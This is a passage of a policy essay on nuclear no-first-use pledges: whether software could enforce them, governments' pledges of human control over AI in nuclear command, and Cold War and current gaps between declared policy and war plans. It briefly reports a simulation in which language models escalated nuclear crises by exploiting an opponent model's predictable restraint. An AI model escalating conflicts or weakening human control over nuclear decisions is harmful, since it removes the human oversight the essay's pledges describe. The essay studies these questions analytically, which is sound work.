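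America's allies fear that no first use would mean abandonment. The Lowy Institute's *No First Use doctrine would undermine American nuclear deterrence* objects that the United States would withhold its most powerful weapons until an ally had suffered a nuclear attack. Dodge and Payne (2024) go further in *No First Use Threatening Alliance Cohesion, Assurance and Non-Proliferation*, arguing that Washington damages its alliances just by repeatedly considering the idea.

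A lock that enforced no first use would probably alarm allies more than a pledge. Japan could hope that a US president would break a pledge rather than let Tokyo fall, but a working lock would prevent that. Macron objects to rigidity in the other direction too, refusing to give France's European partners a strict guarantee and arguing that it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

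The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No-First-Use Policy Explained* replies that the United States already promises not to use nuclear weapons against most of the world's countries and evidently considers this safe. That does not help Japan, which is worried about China, because the existing promise covers only non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so excludes China. A better reply is that vague nuclear threats may also encourage proliferation. The arms control scholar George Bunn asked how the United States, with the world's strongest conventional forces, could insist that it needs nuclear weapons to answer a chemical attack and still persuade weaker countries that they do not. Sagan thinks that American doctrine influences other countries' decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons, but that nobody can say by how much. The prediction that allies would build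 their own weapons is also untested, since the United States has never adopted the pledge.

This is an objection to making the pledge at all. It is much weaker for China and India, which have already pledged no first use and do not lead alliances that depend on a nuclear guarantee.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot settle all such questions in advance because they do not know which cases will arise and, until one does, have not decided what they want to happen. A rule could be applied mechanically only if people knew every possible combination of circumstances beforehand. Hart was writing about courts, but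 a programmer who encodes a pledge faces the same difficulty and has no judge to consult when an odd case arises.

France reserves the option of a single nuclear warning strike to signal that a conflict has changed in nature. If a strike like this exploded over empty ocean and killed nobody, it would be unclear whether the other side was released from its pledge. A government could wait and decide when it happened, but a programmer would have to decide in advance, for this and every other odd case.

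Some governments deliberately leave their wording open. The 2022 American review allows for nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of "strategic" non-nuclear attacks. An official admitted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy* that the review neither defines the term nor gives examples. NATO similarly refers to threats to the "fundamental security" of any ally. To encode such phrases, a programmer would have to invent a threshold that the government had refused to set.

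No first use is more definite than that. Hart accepted that most words have a core of settled meaning. A nuclear strike on a country that has attacked only with tanks is a clear case of first use, just as a car is a clear case of a vehicle. A constraint could block the clear cases and refer the others to people, but how much of a pledge programmers can encode this way depends on its clauses.

### A machine without a doctrine

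Leaving a pledge out of the software does not make the software neutral. A planning program has to rank its options. If nobody gives nuclear first use a special status, the program will compare it with the other options on speed, targets destroyed and expected losses. A language model also has tendencies from its training, even if nobody has given it a doctrine.

Rivals can exploit a model's predictable tendencies much as they would exploit a declared threshold. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to play with restraint, and opposing models escalated because they expected it not to respond aggressively. This is weak evidence about governments, since all the players were models, but it suggests that a state can lose the benefit of ambiguity without declaring anything if its software behaves predictably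 enough.

A government could try to keep the ambiguity and the constraint by encoding a limit in secret. Bush did something similar without software when he privately ruled out nuclear retaliation and let Iraq believe otherwise. A secret limit would protect against a program that proposed first use, but it could not reassure a rival unaware of it. The limit might not stay secret either. Bush and Baker disclosed the Camp David decision in their memoirs, and Sagan expected that future presidents would feel they had to make more explicit nuclear threats to avoid seeming to bluff again.

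## The case for human judgement as the last check

A lock that blocks a first strike and a filter that hides the option both use software to limit what the person in charge can do. Many officials and scholars object to such limits, whichever doctrine the software enforces. Shanahan writes that launch decisions "should remain the sole domain of human leaders". On this view, a government can automate much of the work around the decision, but a person must make the decision itself at the time, considering the facts of the case.

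One argument for human judgement follows from Hart's point about rules. Courts can cope with the toy car in the park because a judge decides whether the rule applies, and a president could do the same for a warning strike over empty ocean. Agahi adds that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a real threat. It can't easily learn this from history either. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out that there have been few nuclear crises, so there is little data to train on. They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer associated with a false satellite warning in 1983.

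The other argument is about responsibility, since nobody can hold a program to account. Russia has told the UN that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for a decision to use force, and China wants human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility".

A pledge of no first use can conflict with a pledge of human control. If a president orders a nuclear strike on a country that has attacked only with tanks, a human is in control but the order breaks the no-first-use pledge. A lock that blocked the order would uphold no first use by overriding human control, although its supporters could reply that people made the decision earlier, when they installed it.

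The human-control pledge is also a precedent. It is a declared nuclear doctrine about machines, and governments have begun to write it into law and policy. This makes it the closest thing to a trial of turning a nuclear promise into a constraint.

### What governments have promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have since made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

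That factsheet supplies most of the wording in the table below. The rest comes from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Date | Text | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
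| August 2022 | Joint French, British and American paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political commitment |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop", covering "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | National policy |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
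| December 2024 | US defence authorisation act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions" | US law, as a statement of policy |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | National policy |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Not binding |
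| February 2026 | Indian statement in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Political statement |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National policy |
| May 2026 | US report to the same conference | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President’s decisions" | National policy |
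| November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | One official's spoken account |

Pakistan, the seventh state, has told the UN that it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse this principle. Pakistan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats most of the French, British and American wording.

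Only the American act is law. In it, Congress wrote that AI "should not compromise" a principle, without naming a forbidden system or a penalty. The provision also covers less than the Nuclear Posture Review, since it includes the execution of the president's decisions but not the information that goes into them.

In February 2023 the US State Department put the joint wording of 2022 into a draft declaration on military AI that it hoped other countries would sign, the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. By November the wording had been removed. Su and colleagues explain that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had questioned it, and privately worried that it would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

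Washington had more success with China. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the Western statements, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the narrowest of the nuclear texts because it covers only that decision, not the steps before or after it.

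Russia's position may be temporary. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not yet fully studied and worked out the AI they were introducing even for some routine operations.

The UN resolution "demands" human control, although the General Assembly can only recommend it to states. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to go beyond promising such control by publishing policies that put it into practice and, without harming national security, telling other countries how they do so. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

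No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, even though its preamble quotes earlier pledges by four of them. They may have had various reasons, but the resolution goes further than those pledges, because it covers whole command systems and calls on each government to explain how it keeps its word.

Most of what followed in 2026 was no more precise. In September Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television an understanding that humans would stay in charge of military AI. He referred to "major" military action in general and did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi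 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On December 4, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

### What the promise leaves undefined

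Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. The 2022 texts call for human oversight of actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision but don't list any.

Public documents already describe many of the steps in planning and deciding on nuclear use, so a list of them would not be hard to start. In the United States, STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the defense secretary approves the plans. In India, an executive council supplies information to the political council. Russia's published doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches and to judging whether a conventional attack is a critical threat. A government could mark the steps on such a list that only a person may carry out, but none has done so publicly.

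Keeping a human "in the loop" can mean different things. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which was written for weapons in general, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve anything. In nuclear command, "in the loop" has historically meant more than approval. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes a description in which people check and analyse what the warning systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision.

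Diplomats have argued about human control of conventional weapons since 2014, but they have not agreed on a definition that nuclear policy could use. Russia rejects the term "meaningful human control" because international law does not define it. Britain says the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. The United States mostly avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can steer every weapon from launch to impact. It sets a higher standard for nuclear weapons, but the wording is just as open to interpretation.

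The 2022 American text requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, whereas the 2026 text requires one "for informing and executing" them. Even a small edit like this can matter, because the newer version could mean a person at every step or a person somewhere in the process.

This vagueness matters in practice because software is reaching the "informing" stage first. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). He was describing the analysis of large streams of data across the whole command, which does more than plan nuclear strikes. Still, anyone applying the American pledge would have to decide whether such analysis is "critical to informing" the president.

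### One imagined system, three readings

Suppose a country builds a system whose sensors pick up 200 signals in an hour. Its software discards 197 of them as glitches or harmless objects and reports the other three as a probable missile attack. It then compares 20 possible responses, shows the president a ranked list of the best three, and drafts the order for whichever one he picks. There is no public evidence that any country has such a system.

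The president has six minutes. The briefing takes two, reviewing the options takes two more, and confirming his identity and sending the order takes one, which leaves him one minute to question any of it.

Whether he is "in control" depends on how one reads the pledge. If it means only that a person must make the final decision, the system would satisfy the Biden–Xi sentence and probably the American act, because nothing launches until he approves it. This would be true even if he approved the first option without reading it.

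A stricter reading, and the natural one of the 2022 texts, requires a person at every critical step. The result then depends on which steps count as critical. Discarding 197 signals and 17 options surely shapes the decision, and software does both. The country could add one officer to check the warning and another to check the ranking. But if the first sees only the three signals the software kept, and the second only the three options, they are confirming its selections. To exercise control, they would need to see some of what it discarded, which takes time.

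On the most demanding reading, the person must be able to exercise judgement. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, gives some idea of what that requires. People need enough information about the system and the situation, and they must be able to limit the system's targets, change its objectives and switch it off. The president fails this test because, although he can refuse all three options, he can't find out in one minute why the software rejected the other 17, or whether one of the discarded signals would have shown the warning to be false.

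If staff officers replaced the software, the president would still have one minute and would still choose from a short list that somebody else prepared. By the third reading, much of the existing American procedure for launch on warning would fail too. The software makes the selection harder to question, but it does not cause the lack of time.

None of the readings protects a no-first-use pledge. If the three signals were a fault, the president's order would start a nuclear war, but a person would still count as in control on the first reading and perhaps on the second. The same would be true if there were no warning and the president ordered a nuclear first strike that the software had ranked as the top option in a conventional war.

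### A decision in name only

Critics of the human-control pledge focus on the gap between approving a decision and making one. Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) calls such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them. Kimball's warning against lists of options from an algorithm concerns the same gap.

The pledge may also forbid something that few leaders want to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand large decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, for instance, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. If the argument is right, governments gave up very little by making the pledge, which would help to explain why seven rivals made it. It would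 also explain why they have been slower to accept limits on the warning and planning software that their armed forces want.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* replies that a president with only minutes to decide cannot today fit a response closely to the circumstances. In that time, a decision-support tool might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several tailored alternatives, letting him choose with "more care, consideration, and nuance". The article accepts that he might still decide less well than he would with hours or days and a large staff, but it compares his decision using the tool with the one he would otherwise have to make in those same few minutes.

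I think this reply succeeds against the claim that a computer-made menu is hollow by nature.

Presidents have always chosen from lists that other people drew up. That argument is weaker on what happens to the time the software saves. If the software finishes in ten seconds and the president keeps his six minutes, he gains several minutes for questions, but he loses them if commanders treat the speed as a reason to act sooner. Kimball expects pressure to act sooner, because AI appeals to armed forces partly by letting them operate faster.

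An exercise could show how much the software's ranking determines officials' decisions. Researchers would give two groups of experienced officials the same crisis and three options, changing only which option the software ranks first. If 80% of each group chose the top option, the ranking would be determining most of the choices. If both groups mostly chose the same option regardless of its position, the officials would be using their own judgement. A government could run this test in secret and set a pass mark before it bought the software.

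### Making the promise operational

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 are attempts to fill gaps in the pledge. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards".

Kimball offers the most concrete list of safeguards. He wants barriers in command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that lacks human approval. Early-warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority. Armed forces would not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a nuclear war. Governments would report regularly to a standing group of experts, and his September article adds independent audits. He wants legislation and international agreements because national policies and executive orders are too easy to change.

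In the imagined system, the physical gap would stop a software fault from turning a warning into a launch, but the president would still have six minutes. The ban on target selection would help more, because people would have to draw up at least the nuclear options themselves. Neither measure would restore the 197 discarded signals.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by discussing particular functions, so that they could identify which features of AI they find destabilising in warning, planning or communications. They also propose strict testing standards, with tougher requirements for riskier systems, as in the European Union's AI Act. A shutdown mechanism, modelled on one that technology companies promised in Seoul in 2024, could serve as a last resort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls on the United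 States to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command more systematically, and warns that countries may have no way to verify each other's human control. Partly for that reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that states impose limits on themselves and use AI to strengthen human oversight.

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This proposal would help the president most, though it has little to do with AI. If he did not have to decide before the missiles landed, he could ask for the discarded signals, reject the ranking and call for other options. But enough weapons, and the links that carry his order to them, would have to survive an attack.

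Supporters of human judgement could also accept a modest version of the pledge in software. The planning software could label every option that would break the government's no-first-use policy and require the president to confirm that he had read the label before the order went out. This would take a few seconds and leave the decision with him. Like any restriction a leader can lift, it would do little to reassure a rival.

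## Do nuclear pledges match the war plans?

Software that labels an option as a breach of no first use needs a definition of the policy to check against. An engineer could take it from the government's public pledge or from the guidance behind its war plan. If the two conflict, the software can apply only one.

Paul Nitze, an American official, led the drafting of NSC-68, a 1950 paper on Cold War strategy. In a January 1956 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he distinguished two senses of the word "policy". Action policy consists of the guidelines a government expects to follow in various contingencies, while declaratory policy consists of statements it makes for their political and psychological effect. An operational plan is close to action policy but not the same, because forces may hold a plan that their leaders never intend to use.

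Nitze had seen declared policies diverge from actual plans. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, recounts that he was in the audience in January 1954 when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the policy that became known as "massive retaliation". Nitze did not find a blanket nuclear threat believable. Stalin had approved the attack on South Korea in 1950 even though the United States held a near-monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs.

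Four years before that speech, Nitze had considered the opposite policy. In a memorandum of January 1950, quoted in *America's Cold Warrior*, he leaned towards "such a revision of our strategic plans" as would allow nuclear use only in retaliation. The plans would have needed revising because they did not limit American forces to retaliation. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes NSC-30, a secret memorandum of September 1948 that instructed the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war and to "plan accordingly". The president would decide whether to use them, and the memorandum advised against announcing his decision in advance. From 1949 the planners added missions, including one code-named Romeo, which would use smaller nuclear weapons against Soviet troops advancing on western Europe. If Truman had pledged no first use without changing these plans, his forces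 would still have been preparing to break the pledge.

The plans were not a reliable guide either. Truman refused to tell his planners exactly how many bombs the country had, and several of their plans listed more targets than there were bombs.

Njolstad separates what a government declares from what it buys, how it chooses targets and where it deploys its weapons. Historians can sometimes find Cold War targeting plans in archives. Outsiders have to infer China's and India's current plans from purchases, deployments and stray remarks, which are much weaker evidence.

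### The Soviet pledge of 1982

The Soviet Union promised in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. But the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) reported that Soviet military doctrine was "preeminently concerned with first use" and had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". Soviet officers believed that whichever side delivered the first massed nuclear strike would gain a decisive advantage, perhaps enough to win the war.

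CIA analysts did not think Moscow wanted a nuclear war. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact believed it had the stronger conventional forces and could probably win without nuclear weapons. The analysts judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to forestall a large-scale NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat. Pact theorists considered defeat a remote possibility, so they gave serious attention only to forestalling a NATO strike.

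Soviet theorists recognised that the expected conventional victory could lead straight to general nuclear war. If Warsaw Pact armies broke through in West Germany, NATO would probably use a few nuclear weapons to stop them. The Soviets expected this to fail and NATO to follow with a massive strike. Soviet doctrine called for a massed strike as soon as they detected that NATO intended one, so the Soviet Union might fire the first large salvo.

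The danger would have been greatest at the Rhine. Pact planners thought NATO was virtually certain to use nuclear weapons to hold the river, and no major Pact exercise had simulated an advance beyond it without either side using them. The CIA judged that the Soviet threshold for pre-emption would be much lower there, partly because Soviet commanders doubted they could detect NATO's preparations in time. They would have had to rely on a forecast of what NATO was about to do.

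A pre-emptive strike of this kind would break the wording of a no-first-use pledge, whatever the officers who ordered it thought NATO intended. But the assessment also contains evidence of restraint. The Soviets were spending heavily to improve their chances of winning without nuclear weapons. The CIA had never detected Pact forces responding with a pre-emptive nuclear strike in exercises that began with a surprise conventional attack by hundreds of NATO aircraft, many of them nuclear-capable. It even thought that Soviet leaders might, in unlikely circumstances, choose not to answer a limited NATO nuclear strike with nuclear weapons.

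Much of this rests on Warsaw Pact military writings and on exercises that American intelligence had observed. The CIA thought Soviet officers misread NATO by projecting their own doctrine onto it, and American analysts could have made the same mistake about the Soviets. The analysts were also judging what the Soviet General Staff would recommend, but the political leadership would make the decision.

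After German reunification, the West German government obtained some 25,000 documents from the East German army, which had destroyed many others. The defence ministry's report on them, published in English by the Cold War International History Project (1992), describes plans for a rapid attack deep into France. Warsaw Pact exercises included nuclear weapons sometimes as a surprise first strike and sometimes as a response. The most detailed example is the 1980 exercise "Comrades-in-Arms", in which a single army group of Soviet and East German troops had about 840 tactical nuclear weapons: 205 longer-range missiles, 380 shorter-range missiles and 255 bombs.

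That exercise took place two years before the pledge, so it cannot show that Moscow was breaking its word. After 1981, the exercise documents contain no operational plans for nuclear use until 1988. One explanation is that the pledge had some effect. Another is that the Pact was practising longer conventional wars for its own military reasons, a trend the CIA also noticed. A third is that the relevant papers were burned. Standing orders required staffs to destroy the documents of the large "Soyuz" exercises afterwards, and only some of those from 1983 survived.

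The surviving papers from the Soyuz-83 exercise contain little evidence that the pledge had changed military thinking. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's commander, said there that a future war would continue until the enemy's total defeat, which meant taking "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction" into account. A 1989 exercise simulated the use of 76 nuclear weapons against the border areas of Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany. In the usual scenario, however, NATO started the war, so a nuclear strike in an exercise was not always meant to be the first.

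Boll (1994), in *By Blood, Not Ballots*, draws a stronger conclusion from the East German files and interviews with former officers. He argues that Pact forces would have received permission to use nuclear weapons from the start of an offensive. He infers this from the war games and acknowledges that nobody has found a record of how the political decision would have been made. The German report found none either. Former East German officials said that the Soviet Union's allies learned nothing about its real plans outside the exercises. The files therefore provide a great deal of evidence about what the armies rehearsed but cannot show what orders Moscow would have given.

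This evidence makes it likely that Soviet forces kept preparing for nuclear first use while their government publicly renounced it. The political leaders were not necessarily lying in 1982. They may have meant the pledge without changing the General Staff's plans, or regarded pre-emption as self-defence that the pledge did not prohibit.

### NATO's threat and McNamara's advice

NATO, by contrast, openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first, and its plans matched that declaration. But at least one of the people responsible for those plans did not want any president to carry them out.

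Under "flexible response", the strategy NATO adopted in 1967, the alliance would first try to stop an attack with conventional forces. If the Warsaw Pact threatened a massive breakthrough, commanders could ask political leaders for permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. A general nuclear attack on the Soviet Union was the last resort. NATO rehearsed this sequence in its exercises. According to the CIA, NATO used nuclear weapons first in every NATO exercise since the mid-1960s that the Pact analysed, although the conventional phase had grown from a few days at most in the early 1960s to about a week by the late 1970s.

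American planners had prepared for first use well before that. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020), a collection of declassified documents, includes a Joint Chiefs of Staff report from the 1961 Berlin crisis. The report describes the targets in the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the national plan for nuclear war, and the enormous destruction that a war over Berlin would have caused. Such a war would most probably have begun with fighting over the roads to the city, so an American president might well have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

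Robert McNamara was defense secretary during that crisis and when NATO adopted flexible response. In 1983 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. He believed both had accepted his advice.

His account has limits as evidence. McNamara was recalling private conversations some two decades later, when he was publicly urging NATO to consider a no-first-use policy. He only believed that the presidents had agreed with him, and neither could be asked to confirm it. Even a president who had quietly accepted his advice might have changed his mind during a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Still, the United States quite plausibly threatened and planned for something its leaders did not intend to do. George H. W. Bush did much the same when he let Iraq fear a nuclear response that he had already ruled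 out.

An engineer in 1967 would not have found McNamara's advice in either the public strategy or the war plan. Any limit on first use existed only in the minds of a few people.

American public statements also conflicted at times. In the years before 2010, Washington promised, with some exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it also hinted that it might use them to answer a chemical or biological attack, which could come from a country covered by the promise. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, called American policy "incoherent, not ambiguous", because its two statements contradicted each other.

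### Orders that the public did not know about

A head of government usually makes a country's nuclear pledges and threats, but other people may also be able to order the use of nuclear weapons. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved an authorisation that allowed military commanders to use them without asking him, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had detailed instructions for carrying it out. They could act when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or from someone entitled to act for him. Among other things, they could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States and defend American territory and major American forces abroad.

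Eisenhower had a sensible reason for pre-delegation. A surprise attack might kill the president or cut off Washington, and an enemy who expected this to paralyse the American response would have more reason to attack. But pre-delegation weakened political control over the first use of nuclear weapons, because a commander whose forces were about to be overrun by conventional troops might have concluded that the conditions for using them were met.

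Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement in modified form, and it was still secret during the 1964 election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, wanted NATO's commander to have some authority over tactical nuclear weapons, and Johnson attacked the idea. In a speech in Seattle that September, Johnson told voters that only the president would decide whether to release nuclear weapons, even though his own standing instructions provided for exceptions.

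Those instructions also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or could not be found during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. Johnson's advisers found this alarming when they reviewed the instructions in October 1968, and Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Until then, the United States had a standing instruction for nuclear first use that few people outside a small circle in Washington and the military commands had read.

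This gap between declared policy and war plans is better documented than any other because the instructions themselves have been declassified, although with deletions. They show what commanders were permitted to do. No commander ever had to decide whether the conditions applied, so nobody knows how broadly commanders would have interpreted those conditions.

### China's unconditional text

China's no-first-use pledge has no exceptions, and its government repeated it unchanged in its November 2025 white paper. China's war plans are secret, and no foreign government has inherited Chinese records comparable to the East German files.

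The best-known evidence of doubt about the no-first-use pledge within the Chinese armed forces is a 2004 textbook for missile force officers. One passage discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats during a conventional war, for example if an enemy with superior conventional weapons threatened to attack nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. Some foreign analysts read this as describing conditions under which China would drop its pledge and use nuclear weapons first. Others think it concerns only what China might threaten in order to stop such attacks, since the same book repeats the no-first-use policy. Because it is a textbook, it also may not reflect China's actual war plans.

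Chinese strategists debated adding conditions to the no-first-use pledge in the same period. They worried particularly about American precision weapons, which might destroy Chinese nuclear missiles without a nuclear explosion. If China kept strictly to the pledge's wording, it could not respond to such an attack with its remaining nuclear missiles. In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that if the United States attacked Chinese territory with precision weapons in a war over Taiwan, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons. He said this was his personal view, and the government reaffirmed the pledge.

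China's 2013 defence white paper left out the usual sentence on no first use, which led to speculation abroad until Chinese officials said the policy had not changed. After interviewing Chinese specialists, the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel concluded in 2015 that Beijing was likely to keep the pledge but allow some ambiguity about how it applied to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. That seems the most reasonable reading of the debate. China appears to have considered exceptions and decided not to write any down, while leaving the United States unsure whether an unwritten one exists.

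The arsenal has since grown quickly. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, it put the figure in the low 600s for 2024 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. Many American officials see this as a reason to doubt the pledge.

China's growing arsenal does not by itself show whether its no-first-use pledge is sincere, because a country that intends only to retaliate must have enough weapons left after being attacked. Suppose an enemy could destroy 90% of China's warheads in a surprise attack and intercept half of those that China then launched. With 200 warheads, China would have 20 left, and 10 would reach their targets. With 600, 30 would reach their targets. If the enemy's weapons improved enough to destroy 97% of the force, only nine of the 600 would get through. A government that took no first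 use seriously and feared American surveillance and missile defences would therefore be expected to build more warheads, but so would a government that wanted options other than retaliation.

How China operates its forces is more informative about its no-first-use pledge than how many warheads it has. Warheads stored away from their missiles are of little use for a surprise attack. China traditionally kept most of its warheads this way, but it has been building large fields of missile silos and moving towards launch on warning, which requires warheads to be on the missiles. These changes remove a physical obstacle to breaking the pledge, though they do not prove that China intends to break it.

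The Pentagon judged in its 2024 report that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. That is an American inference about how Chinese leaders would behave. Nobody outside China has produced a Chinese plan for nuclear first use, but because China's war planning is secret, the lack of one is not strong evidence that its plans match its pledge.

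### India's exceptions and doubts

India's own documents show part of the gap between its pledge and its war plans. The 1999 draft doctrine had no exception for chemical or biological attacks, and the 2003 doctrine added one. The Carnegie Endowment considers this the point at which India abandoned no first use, and quotes Sagan's remark that India was "copying the United States". The Indian government still calls its policy no first use.

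Since then, several senior figures have cast doubt on the rest of the pledge. In November 2016 Manohar Parrikar, the defence minister, asked why India should bind itself instead of just saying it was a responsible nuclear power. His ministry said this was his personal opinion. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said that India had strictly followed the policy but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances. He was speaking at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site, on the anniversary of the death of the prime minister who had adopted the pledge.

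Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, gave a more specific hint in a 2016 book, which described a "potential gray area" about when India might use nuclear weapons first against another nuclear power. India might find it useful to strike first, he wrote, if an adversary had declared that it would certainly use its weapons and India was certain that a launch was imminent. This closely resembles the Soviet plan to pre-empt NATO. Menon's view deserves more weight than a minister's aside because he had held one of the most senior posts in Indian nuclear policy, but he was out of office and describing what was conceivable.

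The political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang took these remarks seriously. They argued in 2019 that India was developing counterforce options, or ways to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. They pointed to more accurate missiles, better surveillance and work on missile defence, which India would not need if it planned only to retaliate against cities. Since a counterforce strike works best before the enemy has fired, these capabilities would make sense for a country considering pre-emption against Pakistan.

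Sceptics doubt that India could destroy all of Pakistan's nuclear launchers. If Pakistan had 60 launchers, and each Indian missile had an 80% chance of destroying its target, India could fire two missiles at each launcher. Each launcher would then have a 4% chance of surviving, and Pakistan would have about two left. But India would need 120 accurate missiles and would have to know where every launcher was. If Pakistan hid ten, about 12 would survive, enough to destroy several Indian cities. Pakistan's launchers are mobile, so it seems reasonable to assume that it could hide ten.

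Accurate missiles are also useful for retaliation. An Indian government might prefer to answer a nuclear attack on its troops by striking Pakistan's remaining launchers instead of killing millions of people in Lahore. India's purchases therefore fit more than one interpretation, and India has no public war plan that would show which is correct. The 2003 text remains official policy, but there is now less confidence that everyone who might have to apply it reads it the same way.

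### How a declared limit reached the planners

Military planners do not always ignore what governments declare, though the Soviet case might suggest they do. American nuclear planners came to accept that a different kind of declared limit, the law of armed conflict, applied to them. *Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan 2025) studies how this happened, using declassified documents and interviews with nine former officials.

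The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, a principle called distinction, and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, a principle called proportionality. Early American nuclear plans ignored both. In 1963 McNamara reported to the president that 533 warheads would be aimed at "urban industry and government control" targets to destroy 150 cities and about 30% of the Soviet bloc's population. In 1977 the United States signed a protocol extending the Geneva Conventions but stated that the new rules did not cover nuclear weapons.

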